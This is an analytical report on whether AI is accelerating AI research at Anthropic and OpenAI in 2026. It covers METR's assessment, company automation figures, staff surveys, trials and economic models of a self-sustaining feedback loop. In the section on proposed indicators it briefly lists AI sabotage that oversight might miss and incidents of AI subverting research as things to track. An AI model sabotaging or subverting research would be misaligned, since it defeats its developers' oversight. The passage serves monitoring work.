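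The slope of the AECI can show a doubling but not its cause. To identify the cause, Anthropic has relied partly on asking its staff. Its February risk report used a staff survey in arguing about the risks of automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May 2026 and thought the survey provided little evidence, because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had already shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility of a large acceleration well before AI fully automates research.

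Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026, was the first model to look like a new break in the trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it was too early to tell, because Mythos was only one data point and the apparent break could also have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic might not be able to repeat.

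In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in a private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements, so the public wording made the result sound much clearer than it was.

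METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. It also says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

### What METR found inside the company

METR's review was part of a larger investigation. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and held around 15 interviews. METR published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

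METR fitted straight lines to the AECI scores of Anthropic's models before and after October 2025. The scores rose by about 15 points a year before that date and by about 29 points a year afterward. The table compares this result with other estimates of the speed-up. The estimates for the system cards (the technical reports that Anthropic publishes with its models) come from the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI means recursive self-improvement. The range across analysis choices comes from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

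| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | at least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7 |
| METR, Anthropic's models including unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, other ways of doing the same analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, with other companies' models added | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) |

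METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card mainly because it includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased ones, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Including internal models makes the record more current, but all models then need to be dated the same way. Dating old models by their public release and new ones by the end of their training would place the new ones several months earlier on the chart and make the line look steeper.

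The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR adds other companies' models has two possible explanations. One is that Anthropic was behind in 2025 and has been catching up. The Rosetta Stone scores support this. Claude Opus 4 scored 2.26 and OpenAI's o3, from about the same time, scored 2.51, a gap of about six ECI points. If Anthropic was still that far behind in October 2025 and caught up over the following year, and if a point is worth roughly the same on both indices, six of the 29 points would be catch-up. The other 23 would be about 1.5 times the old pace.

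Alternatively, rivals may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks in the index. Their 2025 scores would then be too high, and a trend that includes them would understate the real acceleration. There is some support for this too. Ho and colleagues mention an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension in the scores, "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. An index with a lot of mathematics would have undervalued Anthropic's models in those years.

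### Assigning the cause

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and stresses how uncertain this is. It is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, which weakens the explanation Todd suggested for Mythos. The acceleration could still partly come from additional staff, more compute for experiments, better data, and methods learned from competitors. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

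The direct evidence for AI's role comes largely from the company's staff. In informal Slack polls, users of its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats this as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company. The interviews suggested that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and makes few contributions entirely on its own.

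Doubling the rate of progress would require a very large increase in research effort. In the Rosetta Stone estimates, compute accounts for about 0.25 of the 0.55 units of yearly progress and better algorithms for about 0.3. If Anthropic's progress divides in the same way and compute keeps contributing 0.25, doubling the total to 1.1 requires 0.85 from algorithms, nearly three times as much as before. Research effort would then have to be nearly three times what the old trend required if λ is 1, and about eight times if λ is 0.5. METR had expected no large acceleration for much the same reason. Its report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, explains that because of diminishing returns and the dependence on compute, a large acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in other inputs.

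Some of the measured doubling may therefore not reflect this kind of research progress. METR acknowledges that the AECI focuses on tasks with easily checked results, which may exaggerate progress on messier work, and that Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But METR also lists reasons it might have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates have risen again recently.

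Even if METR's central figures are right, they don't quite satisfy Anthropic's test, which concerns the speed-up due to AI. Let g be the measured pace relative to the old trend and a the share of the increase that AI caused. Without AI the pace would have been 1 + (1 − a)(g − 1), so the speed-up from AI alone is

$$\frac{g}{1 + (1-a)(g-1)} = \frac{2}{1 + 0.2 \times 1} \approx 1.7$$

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also gets about 1.7 from METR's numbers, according to Globaia. With the same 80% share, the result would be about 1.2 if the true acceleration were 1.3-fold and about 2.1 if it were threefold, so METR's range includes values on both sides of the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, thinks the report and the policy show that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

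Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had seen data on headcount, compute, and how efficiency had changed in different parts of training, which are the inputs needed for an attribution. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR's own staff did not fully agree.

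Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". In his statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. Withholding details that could help other developers go faster is reasonable if the acceleration is real, but it makes outsiders less likely to see evidence of a feedback loop when that evidence is strong.

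### A jump or a steeper slope

The sceptical reading of the 2026 data is that Anthropic's models made one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise improved at their old pace. Thezvi was never convinced by this but concedes that it was a valid reading of the released models, and argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. The unreleased models do weaken it, but there are few of them, and their training ended within about four months of each other. Over a similarly short period in late 2024, between o1-mini and o1, the public record rose about 1.6 times as fast as its average pace since then. Globaia cites writers at the publication Scheme who think a one-time jump still fits the data as well as a loop does.

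A jump could come from a larger training run, but AI could also cause one by quickly finding the improvements within its reach, as in the apple-picking model.

More time would help to distinguish a single jump from a lasting change in the slope. Suppose Anthropic's models steadily gained 15 points a year and also made a single jump of 14 points after October 2025. They would gain 29 points in the first year, as METR found, but only 15 in the second. If the slope has doubled instead, they would gain about 29 points again in the second year, and if a feedback loop is strengthening, they would gain more than that. By October 2027, the difference between a single jump and a doubled slope would be 14 points, about twice the width of Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro.

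## The AI companies' own figures on how much work AI does

METR could examine Anthropic's internal data, but the public has only what the companies choose to publish. The published figures cover different stages of a process in which AI writes code, the code helps to finish tasks, finished tasks add up to research findings, and the findings speed up AI progress. Companies can count lines of code automatically but can't count faster progress that way, so figures for the later stages are scarcer and depend more on judgement. Those later stages are the ones that matter for the feedback loop.

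### Who writes the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure counts only lines that went into production and can be traced to Claude by Anthropic.

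The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the remaining 20% is still 1.6 times what an engineer produced in 2024, when people wrote nearly everything. Staff seem unlikely to be typing 60% more code than they did before they had a coding agent, and one employee had not written any for about five months. Anthropic acknowledges that its tracing has gaps and that other software generates some of the code automatically, so most of the remaining 20% probably wasn't written by people either.

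Even if AI wrote 100% of a company's code, that would not show that it had automated software development. For decades, compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions, have written nearly all the instructions that computers run, without making software development automatic.

The number of lines is also a poor measure of the gain, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates it. Similar inflation appears outside Anthropic. GitHub, which stores much of the world's software, recorded about a billion code changes in all of 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year, but it is hard to believe that the world's software is improving 14 times as fast.

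Companies also count how long their agents run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents ran for less time in total than people worked. How much this adds to research depends on the value of an agent's hour. If it is worth a tenth of a researcher's hour, the agents add 31% to the staff's labour, and if it is worth a full hour, they roughly quadruple it.

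### Which tasks AI can finish

Success rates are more informative than running time. Anthropic counts a coding session as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, a copy of Claude judges the sessions. Staff also decide what to delegate, so part of the rise could come from people learning which requests work.

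The time saved also depends on how long it takes to explain a task and check the result. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours by hand, handing it to AI takes c hours of explaining and checking, and the person does the whole task by hand if the AI fails. With a success rate of p, the expected time is

$$c + (1-p) \times 8$$

At a success rate of 76%, AI makes the person 2.7 times as fast if explaining and checking take one hour, but only 1.35 times as fast if they take four. At the 26% success rate of six months earlier, working with AI would have been slower than working without it if explaining and checking took four hours.

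OpenAI found that success rates on its own researchers' tasks rose between January and July 2026, counting only tasks whose outcome an AI classifier could establish. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

In September, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition is hard to test because it sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how often a person steps in. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

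Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to cover all of the company's research. It rates kinds of work on a scale from 0, where AI isn't involved, to 5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

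Some coverage made this sound stronger. Ghaffary's headline, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, omits the human supervision that is part of the definition of level 4.

The scale comes from Epoch AI, which used a literature review and brainstorming to divide AI research into over sixty tasks. Epoch AI calls the result a first attempt. OpenAI uses the same list to classify what its agents do, and finds that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of their output. Anthropic had its own models make the ratings for its index, and those models may share the blind spots of the models that did the work.

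The jump from 1% to 26% in six months may also look more dramatic than it is, because the index counts work above a threshold. Suppose the difficulty of research tasks for AI follows a bell curve, and AI advances along it at a constant pace. If that pace raises the share from 1% to 26% in one half-year, it would raise it to 85% in the next and above 99% in the one after that. A steep rise in the share, like one in benchmark scores, therefore isn't evidence that AI progress is accelerating.

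The index doesn't convert into a speed-up either, because the speed-up depends mostly on how much time Claude saves on work it doesn't lead. Suppose the shares reflect how long the work would take people without AI, Claude saves 90% of the human time on the 26% it leads, and 10% of the work is out of its reach. Staff would then be 2.2 times as fast as without AI if collaboration on the remaining 64% saves half the time, but 1.4 times as fast if it saves a tenth.

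### Results from research tasks

Anthropic gives each new model the same job, which is to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

METR's agents gained only 1 to 1.5% on the heavily optimised speedrun code, so Anthropic's starting code evidently left a lot of room for improvement. Anthropic warns against treating its figure of 52 as a real-world gain in training speed. The comparison between its models is sound because they all started from the same code.

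Anthropic also gave agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% means the strong model does only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two researchers scored about 23% in about a week. The agents scored 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. Two people working full time for a week put in only about 80 hours. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

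To test models' judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and showed models the work up to that point. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the model's proposed next step with the human's. Mythos Preview won 64% of these comparisons, against 51% for the best model of November 2025. Anthropic acknowledges that picking moments when people went wrong favours the models, so the increase over time is more informative than the 64%. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models won only about 20%.

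OpenAI reports how many experiments its researchers run. The number per researcher who ran at least one reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot since 2025. The count doesn't measure how valuable the experiments are. In the same month, OpenAI restricted work on its most capable model, Astra, for security reasons. The chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week, and about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. Researchers evidently found other experiments to run, but if those were less valuable, research slowed.

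### What the staff believe

The simplest way to estimate uplift is to ask people. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In an earlier survey, Anthropic staff reported a 50% productivity gain, and 27% of the work they did with Claude's help consisted of tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

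These additional tasks make uplift hard to define. In April 2026, for example, Claude produced over 800 fixes for one type of software error at Anthropic. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But no company would have assigned someone to that job for four years, so the fixes were worth less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's time.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. Without AI, she does ten analyses that take three hours each and builds one dashboard in ten hours. AI doesn't help with the analyses, but it cuts the time for a dashboard to one hour, so she now builds ten dashboards in the same ten hours. Her old tasks would take 31 hours with AI, so by that measure she is about 1.3 times as productive. Her new tasks would take 130 hours without AI, so by that measure she is 3.25 times as productive. If the nine extra dashboards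 are of little use, the lower figure is closer to the truth. Price indices have the same problem when buyers switch to goods that have become cheaper.

METR (2026) tried to separate the two meanings by surveying 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they do now, which would make their estimates too high. However, the March poll specified projects they would have worked on regardless.

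Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and AI enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. Two of the questions about value should have produced matching answers but didn't. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could see public results from two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the organisation's earlier research on how badly people estimate such gains.

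METR advises AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers or productivity researchers instead of the staff who use the tools. Managers see which projects get finished and are less likely to mistake activity for productivity.

### Trials with and without AI

METR's earlier research was a randomised trial using data from February to June 2025. According to Fortune (2025), 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on projects they were already working on, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers still thought that AI had helped, and on average they overestimated its effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

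AI coding tools have improved greatly since then, so this is no longer good evidence about how useful AI is, though it is still good evidence about how reliable self-reports are. Respondents to the 2026 survey recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, in the middle of the period when METR had measured a loss. They were different people doing different work from those METR had studied, but the mismatch is some reason to doubt what they recalled.

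METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In METR (2026), the ten developers who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because people had become unwilling to work without AI. Some developers refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

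A trial can miss most of AI's effect if developers hold back a few tasks. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take four hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total by 32%, from 56 hours to 38. But if the developer doesn't submit the tenth task, because it might be randomly assigned to be done by hand, the trial will show no effect.

This kind of trial gets harder to run as AI improves. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same task. Its pilot comparing two Claude models avoids refusals because nobody has to give up AI, but it can't measure the total gain from using AI. Trials on open-source software also leave out the time AI researchers spend waiting for chips.

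### Why the gains shrink

Much of the gap between eight times as much code and a modest gain in progress follows from simple arithmetic. The table works through an example step by step, assuming that AI makes researchers eight times as fast at coding, that staff account for a third of research spending, and that λ is 0.5. As before, these values are illustrations, not estimates for Anthropic.

| Gain from AI | Coding was a quarter of staff time | Coding was half of staff time |
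|---|---|---|
| Speed of coding | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| Output of staff | 1.28-fold | 1.78-fold |
| Research effort | 1.09-fold | 1.21-fold |
| Growth rate of efficiency, at first | 1.04-fold | 1.10-fold |

If efficiency was tripling every year, its pace would initially rise to about 3.14-fold a year in the first case and 3.35-fold in the second, so an eightfold gain at the start of the chain would be barely detectable at the end.

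Bottlenecks in real organisations further reduce the gains from AI. Anthropic reports that human review of the additional code has become a new bottleneck. The company also has far more new ideas and projects than it can pursue. OpenAI expects the overall pace of its research to rise less than the amount of code it produces or the number of experiments it runs, and thinks that computing power may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease. Anthropic's August risk report put the company's overall speed-up below twofold, five months after staff had estimated their own gain at fourfold.

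If AI does 90% of the staff's work instantly, their output rises tenfold, because they can spend all their time on the remaining 10%. At 95% it rises twentyfold, and at 99% a hundredfold. The last few tasks to be automated therefore raise output far more than the first ones, and a company could see disappointing gains for years before they became very large.

Bottlenecks also change over time, and human code review doesn't look like a permanent one. Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change to its code. A retrospective test found that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website, which is still some way from replacing human reviewers.

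### What companies could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes fourteen indicators that would cover more of the chain. It groups them by how a company would collect them.

| Method | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI scores on research tasks; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; compute efficiency |
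| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work; incidents of AI subverting research |
| Company records | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; uses of compute; compute's share of research spending; actions AI may take without approval |

Many of these measures concern oversight more than speed, and some serve both purposes. Time-tracking software, for example, could show whether the hours researchers save on coding go into new research or into checking what AI wrote. If AI produces more of the work and its defect rate also rises, the time spent fixing defects will later offset some of the apparent gain.

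Chan and colleagues think a company can track relatively easily how it uses compute, what share of its spending goes to compute and how many researchers it has. They suggest that governments collect these figures in confidence, perhaps publishing only industry totals, because some are commercially sensitive. Outsiders could start by estimating headcount and compute from public sources.

So far, companies mostly decide for themselves what to disclose. Chan, Winter and colleagues find that existing mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI inside a developer's own research or don't specify which indicators to report. OpenAI and Google have described their internal use partly in words. Google, for example, says it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code, "to different degrees depending on the task". Every developer also publishes different statistics,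 as Tadepalli points out, so the figures can't be used to compare companies.

Anthropic plans to keep publishing its measurements. Ghaffary reports that it will also give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to its own employees'. Regular publication would help a good deal if the definitions stayed fixed, because even a biased measure can show changes over time.

For estimating the feedback loop, the most useful item on Chan, Winter and colleagues' list of possible requirements is how research spending is divided among staff, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI that does research. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the last of these, but OpenAI has since released some. By mid-August 2026, its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. The average must therefore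 be at least $940 a day, or about $235,000 per researcher over 250 working days a year. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower, and it hasn't published matching figures for salaries and experiments, so outsiders can't yet calculate AI's share of research effort from this data.

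## Two calibrations of the feedback loop in 2026

The companies' figures show that AI is doing a growing share of the research, but not whether the feedback loop is strong enough to keep progress accelerating by itself. Answering that requires a model that combines such figures with estimates of efficiency growth and research effort. Two papers attempted this in 2026. In September, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop was too weak to sustain acceleration but was getting stronger. In October, Tadepalli found that the data were about equally compatible with a self-sustaining loop and a fading one.

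### What one capability point costs and returns

Acceleration sustains itself if rθ exceeds 1, where r is the returns to research and θ is the strength of the link from better AI back to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues split θ into two steps, because better algorithms first have to make models more capable, and more capable models then have to add to research effort:

$$r \times \varepsilon_{C,A} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} > 1$$

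The term $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ measures how much capability rises with efficiency, and $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ measures how much research effort rises with capability. Capability is in ECI points, and the percentages per point in this section are continuously compounded.

For r, they assume that efficiency, staff and experimental compute all triple every year, so r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. For $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, they assume that a gain in efficiency is worth as much as an equal gain in training compute. Across models, the ECI rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural log of training compute. They found almost no evidence on $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, so they calculate how large it would have to be. The answer is 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per ECI point.

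The threshold can also be expressed as the research effort needed per point. Tripling efficiency requires tripling research effort and adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7.1 points, so each point takes about 15% more effort. The loop sustains itself if each point raises research productivity by at least that much. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

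To estimate the actual return, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Anthropic's coding agent in February 2025 and scored 16 points less. They assume that AI gave no uplift then, and that it gave the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026:

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

A return of 9% is below the 15% threshold and puts θ at about 0.56. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But the 9% is an average over 16 points, so it could hide a recent rise. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, each would have returned 17%, which is above the threshold. Acceleration depends on the return on the next point, which nobody has measured.

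### Changing the inputs

The first row of the table uses the only set of values that Cunningham and colleagues give. The other rows apply their formula to different inputs, so those results are not theirs.

| Assumption | Threshold per ECI point | Would a 9% return pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 15% | No |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 7% | Yes |
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 42% | No |
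| Staff double every year instead of tripling, with a third of spending | 13% | No |

The lowest and highest published estimates collected are rates of 1.5-fold and 10-fold, so the conclusion appears to depend entirely on which one is right.

The 10-fold case doesn't fit the other numbers, though. At 6.5 points per unit, 10-fold efficiency growth would add 15 ECI points a year by itself. The record score has been rising by only about 14 points a year, and some of that must come from training compute, which has been growing four- to fivefold a year. With the original threefold efficiency growth, efficiency and compute together would add about 17 points a year, which is much closer to the observed 14.

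The slope of 6.5 is probably too high as well. It comes from a comparison across all models, which attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to compute. The Rosetta Stone paper by Ho and colleagues compared models within the same family and found a slope equivalent to about 4 ECI points. With that slope, 10-fold efficiency growth gives a threshold of 12%, still above a 9% return. The paper's central estimate of 6-fold growth gives 15% again. A lower slope goes with faster efficiency growth, and the two changes largely cancel out, so the threshold is less sensitive at the optimistic end than the table suggests.

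The estimate of the return is weaker. If the true uplift was twofold, each point returned about 4%. The calculation also treats a gain in people's output as a gain in total research effort, although Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that labour is only part of research. If staff account for a third of research spending, a fourfold uplift raises total effort by a factor of only 1.6, or about 3% per point. θ would then be about 0.19, and the loop would sustain itself only if r exceeded 5.

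Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the return without surveys. They assume that AI labour equals inference compute multiplied by a quality factor, $C^{\gamma}$. One more ECI point then raises research effort by γ times the share of research spending that goes to inference. Estimates from 2023 of how developers can trade training compute against inference compute imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, inference would have to take up about half of research spending for the return to reach the 15% threshold. If inference took up a fifth, each point would raise research effort by 3 to 6%. They warn that this estimate of γ is out of date and combines two studies of different tasks and models.

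The calibration leaves out some feedback loops that would make acceleration easier. More capable models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, and more efficient inference lets the same chips supply more AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues think the second loop is currently weak, because the agents in METR's speedrun experiment soon stopped gaining from more spending.

Acceleration might also be narrow. AI could rapidly get better at optimising algorithms, the skill the feedback loop depends on, without improving as fast at work where results are harder to check. Research benchmarks would then show an acceleration that had little effect on the wider economy.

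### When AI labour surges

The formula for r assumes steady growth, but AI labour has not grown steadily. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had risen 100-fold in six months.

The effect on research effort depends on the share of research spending that inference reaches. If that share rises from 0.2% to 20% in half a year while everything else keeps tripling annually, research effort gains about an extra 20% over the half-year. Effort then grows at a pace of about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold. Efficiency takes time to respond. If it is still tripling annually, dividing its growth rate by that of effort gives an r of 0.73 instead of 1, and the threshold appears to rise from 15% to 21%. Research hasn't become any harder in this example, but the formula makes the loop look weaker because efficiency hasn't yet responded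 to the rapid increase in AI labour.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid this error by pairing an efficiency estimate from 2024 with the growth in effort before the surge. Their r therefore describes AI research before the surge, and they leave measuring it outside steady growth to future work.

### Why more copies may not be enough

The production function behind r treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

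His own model divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and people do the rest. Efficiency is how much work AI does on its tasks per unit of inference compute. The tasks are complements, so extra work on one task only partly makes up for too little work on another. The table, calculated from his formula, shows how much research gets done compared with what the human staff could do alone.

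| AI labour relative to human staff | AI can do half of the tasks | AI can do 90% of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 10 times | 4.3-fold | 11-fold |
| 100 times | 5.5-fold | 68-fold |
| Unlimited | 5.9-fold | about 370-fold |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, unlimited AI labour raises output less than sixfold, because people are still needed for the other half. If AI can do 90% but supplies only as much labour as the staff, output merely doubles. A runaway loop therefore needs both margins to improve quickly enough, which gives two conditions:

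$$r_E = \frac{g_{\nu}}{g_R} > 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_C = \frac{k\, s\, g_h}{(1-\sigma)\, g_R} > 1$$

The first is the usual returns to research, except that $g_{\nu}$ is the growth of inference efficiency. Tadepalli puts $g_{\nu}$ at 0.92 a year and the growth of research staff, $g_R$, at 0.86, so their ratio, $r_E$, is 1.07.

The second condition concerns capability. There is no published list of which research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which grew at a rate $g_h$ of 1.93 a year after 2023. He attributes a share s of 0.46 of that growth to software. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. He estimates k, which measures how quickly the amount of work falls off as tasks get longer, at 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. With σ, the ease of substituting one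 task for another, at 0.61, he gets an $r_C$ of 3.45.

### A simulation with an even split

To account for uncertainty in the inputs, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations from ranges based on published estimates.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns, $r_E$ | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns, $r_C$ | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
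| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli's 49% is a share of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share. He says it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws.

Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth met both conditions, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

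Tadepalli's central value for efficiency growth depends on how he combined four sources, whose rates range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. The lowest rate, from Gundlach's work, covers only improvements that help equally at every scale. Leaving it out and scaling up the other weights would raise $r_E$ from 1.07 to about 1.26. Counting experimental compute as part of research effort, which Tadepalli does only at the upper end of his range for $g_R$, would lower $r_E$ to 0.80. If larger gains come only while compute is growing, the lowest rate would apply to a fixed stock of chips, and $r_E$ would be about 0.1. Each choice is defensible, and they give values of $r_E$ both above and below 1.

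Tadepalli points out that, in his model, a policy could rule out a runaway loop by cutting efficiency returns about 6% below the central estimate. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so no regulator could target a cut that precisely.

The capability result is uncertain, partly because Tadepalli estimates k from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Including tasks of one to four hours lowers k to 0.52 and $r_C$ to about 1.4. If tasks can't substitute for one another at all, $r_C$ is about 1.3 with the original k and about 0.5 with the lower one. METR's tasks are also scored automatically and have a clearly defined scope, unlike much research, so time horizons may overstate how much research AI can take over.

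The two calibrations don't contradict each other. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop at its present strength would sustain an acceleration, while Tadepalli asks what happens in the long run if capability and efficiency keep responding to research as they have so far. A loop can be too weak to sustain an acceleration today and still pass Tadepalli's long-run test. His model also leaves out experimental compute, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

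### Whether labour can replace chips

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure that bottleneck by estimating the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, which describes how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is zero, additional researchers are useless without additional compute. If it is above 1, labour can replace enough compute that a fixed stock of chips doesn't cap research effort.

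The table shows the results if AI multiplies research labour while compute stays fixed, and if compute initially accounts for two-thirds of research spending.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1-fold | 1-fold |
| 1 | 2.2-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 2.58 | 3.2-fold | 20-fold |

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. As compute got much cheaper relative to wages, companies used much more of it per employee. The size of that response gives the elasticity. Their first estimate was 2.58, which means that a company uses about six times as much compute per researcher when the price of compute halves relative to wages.

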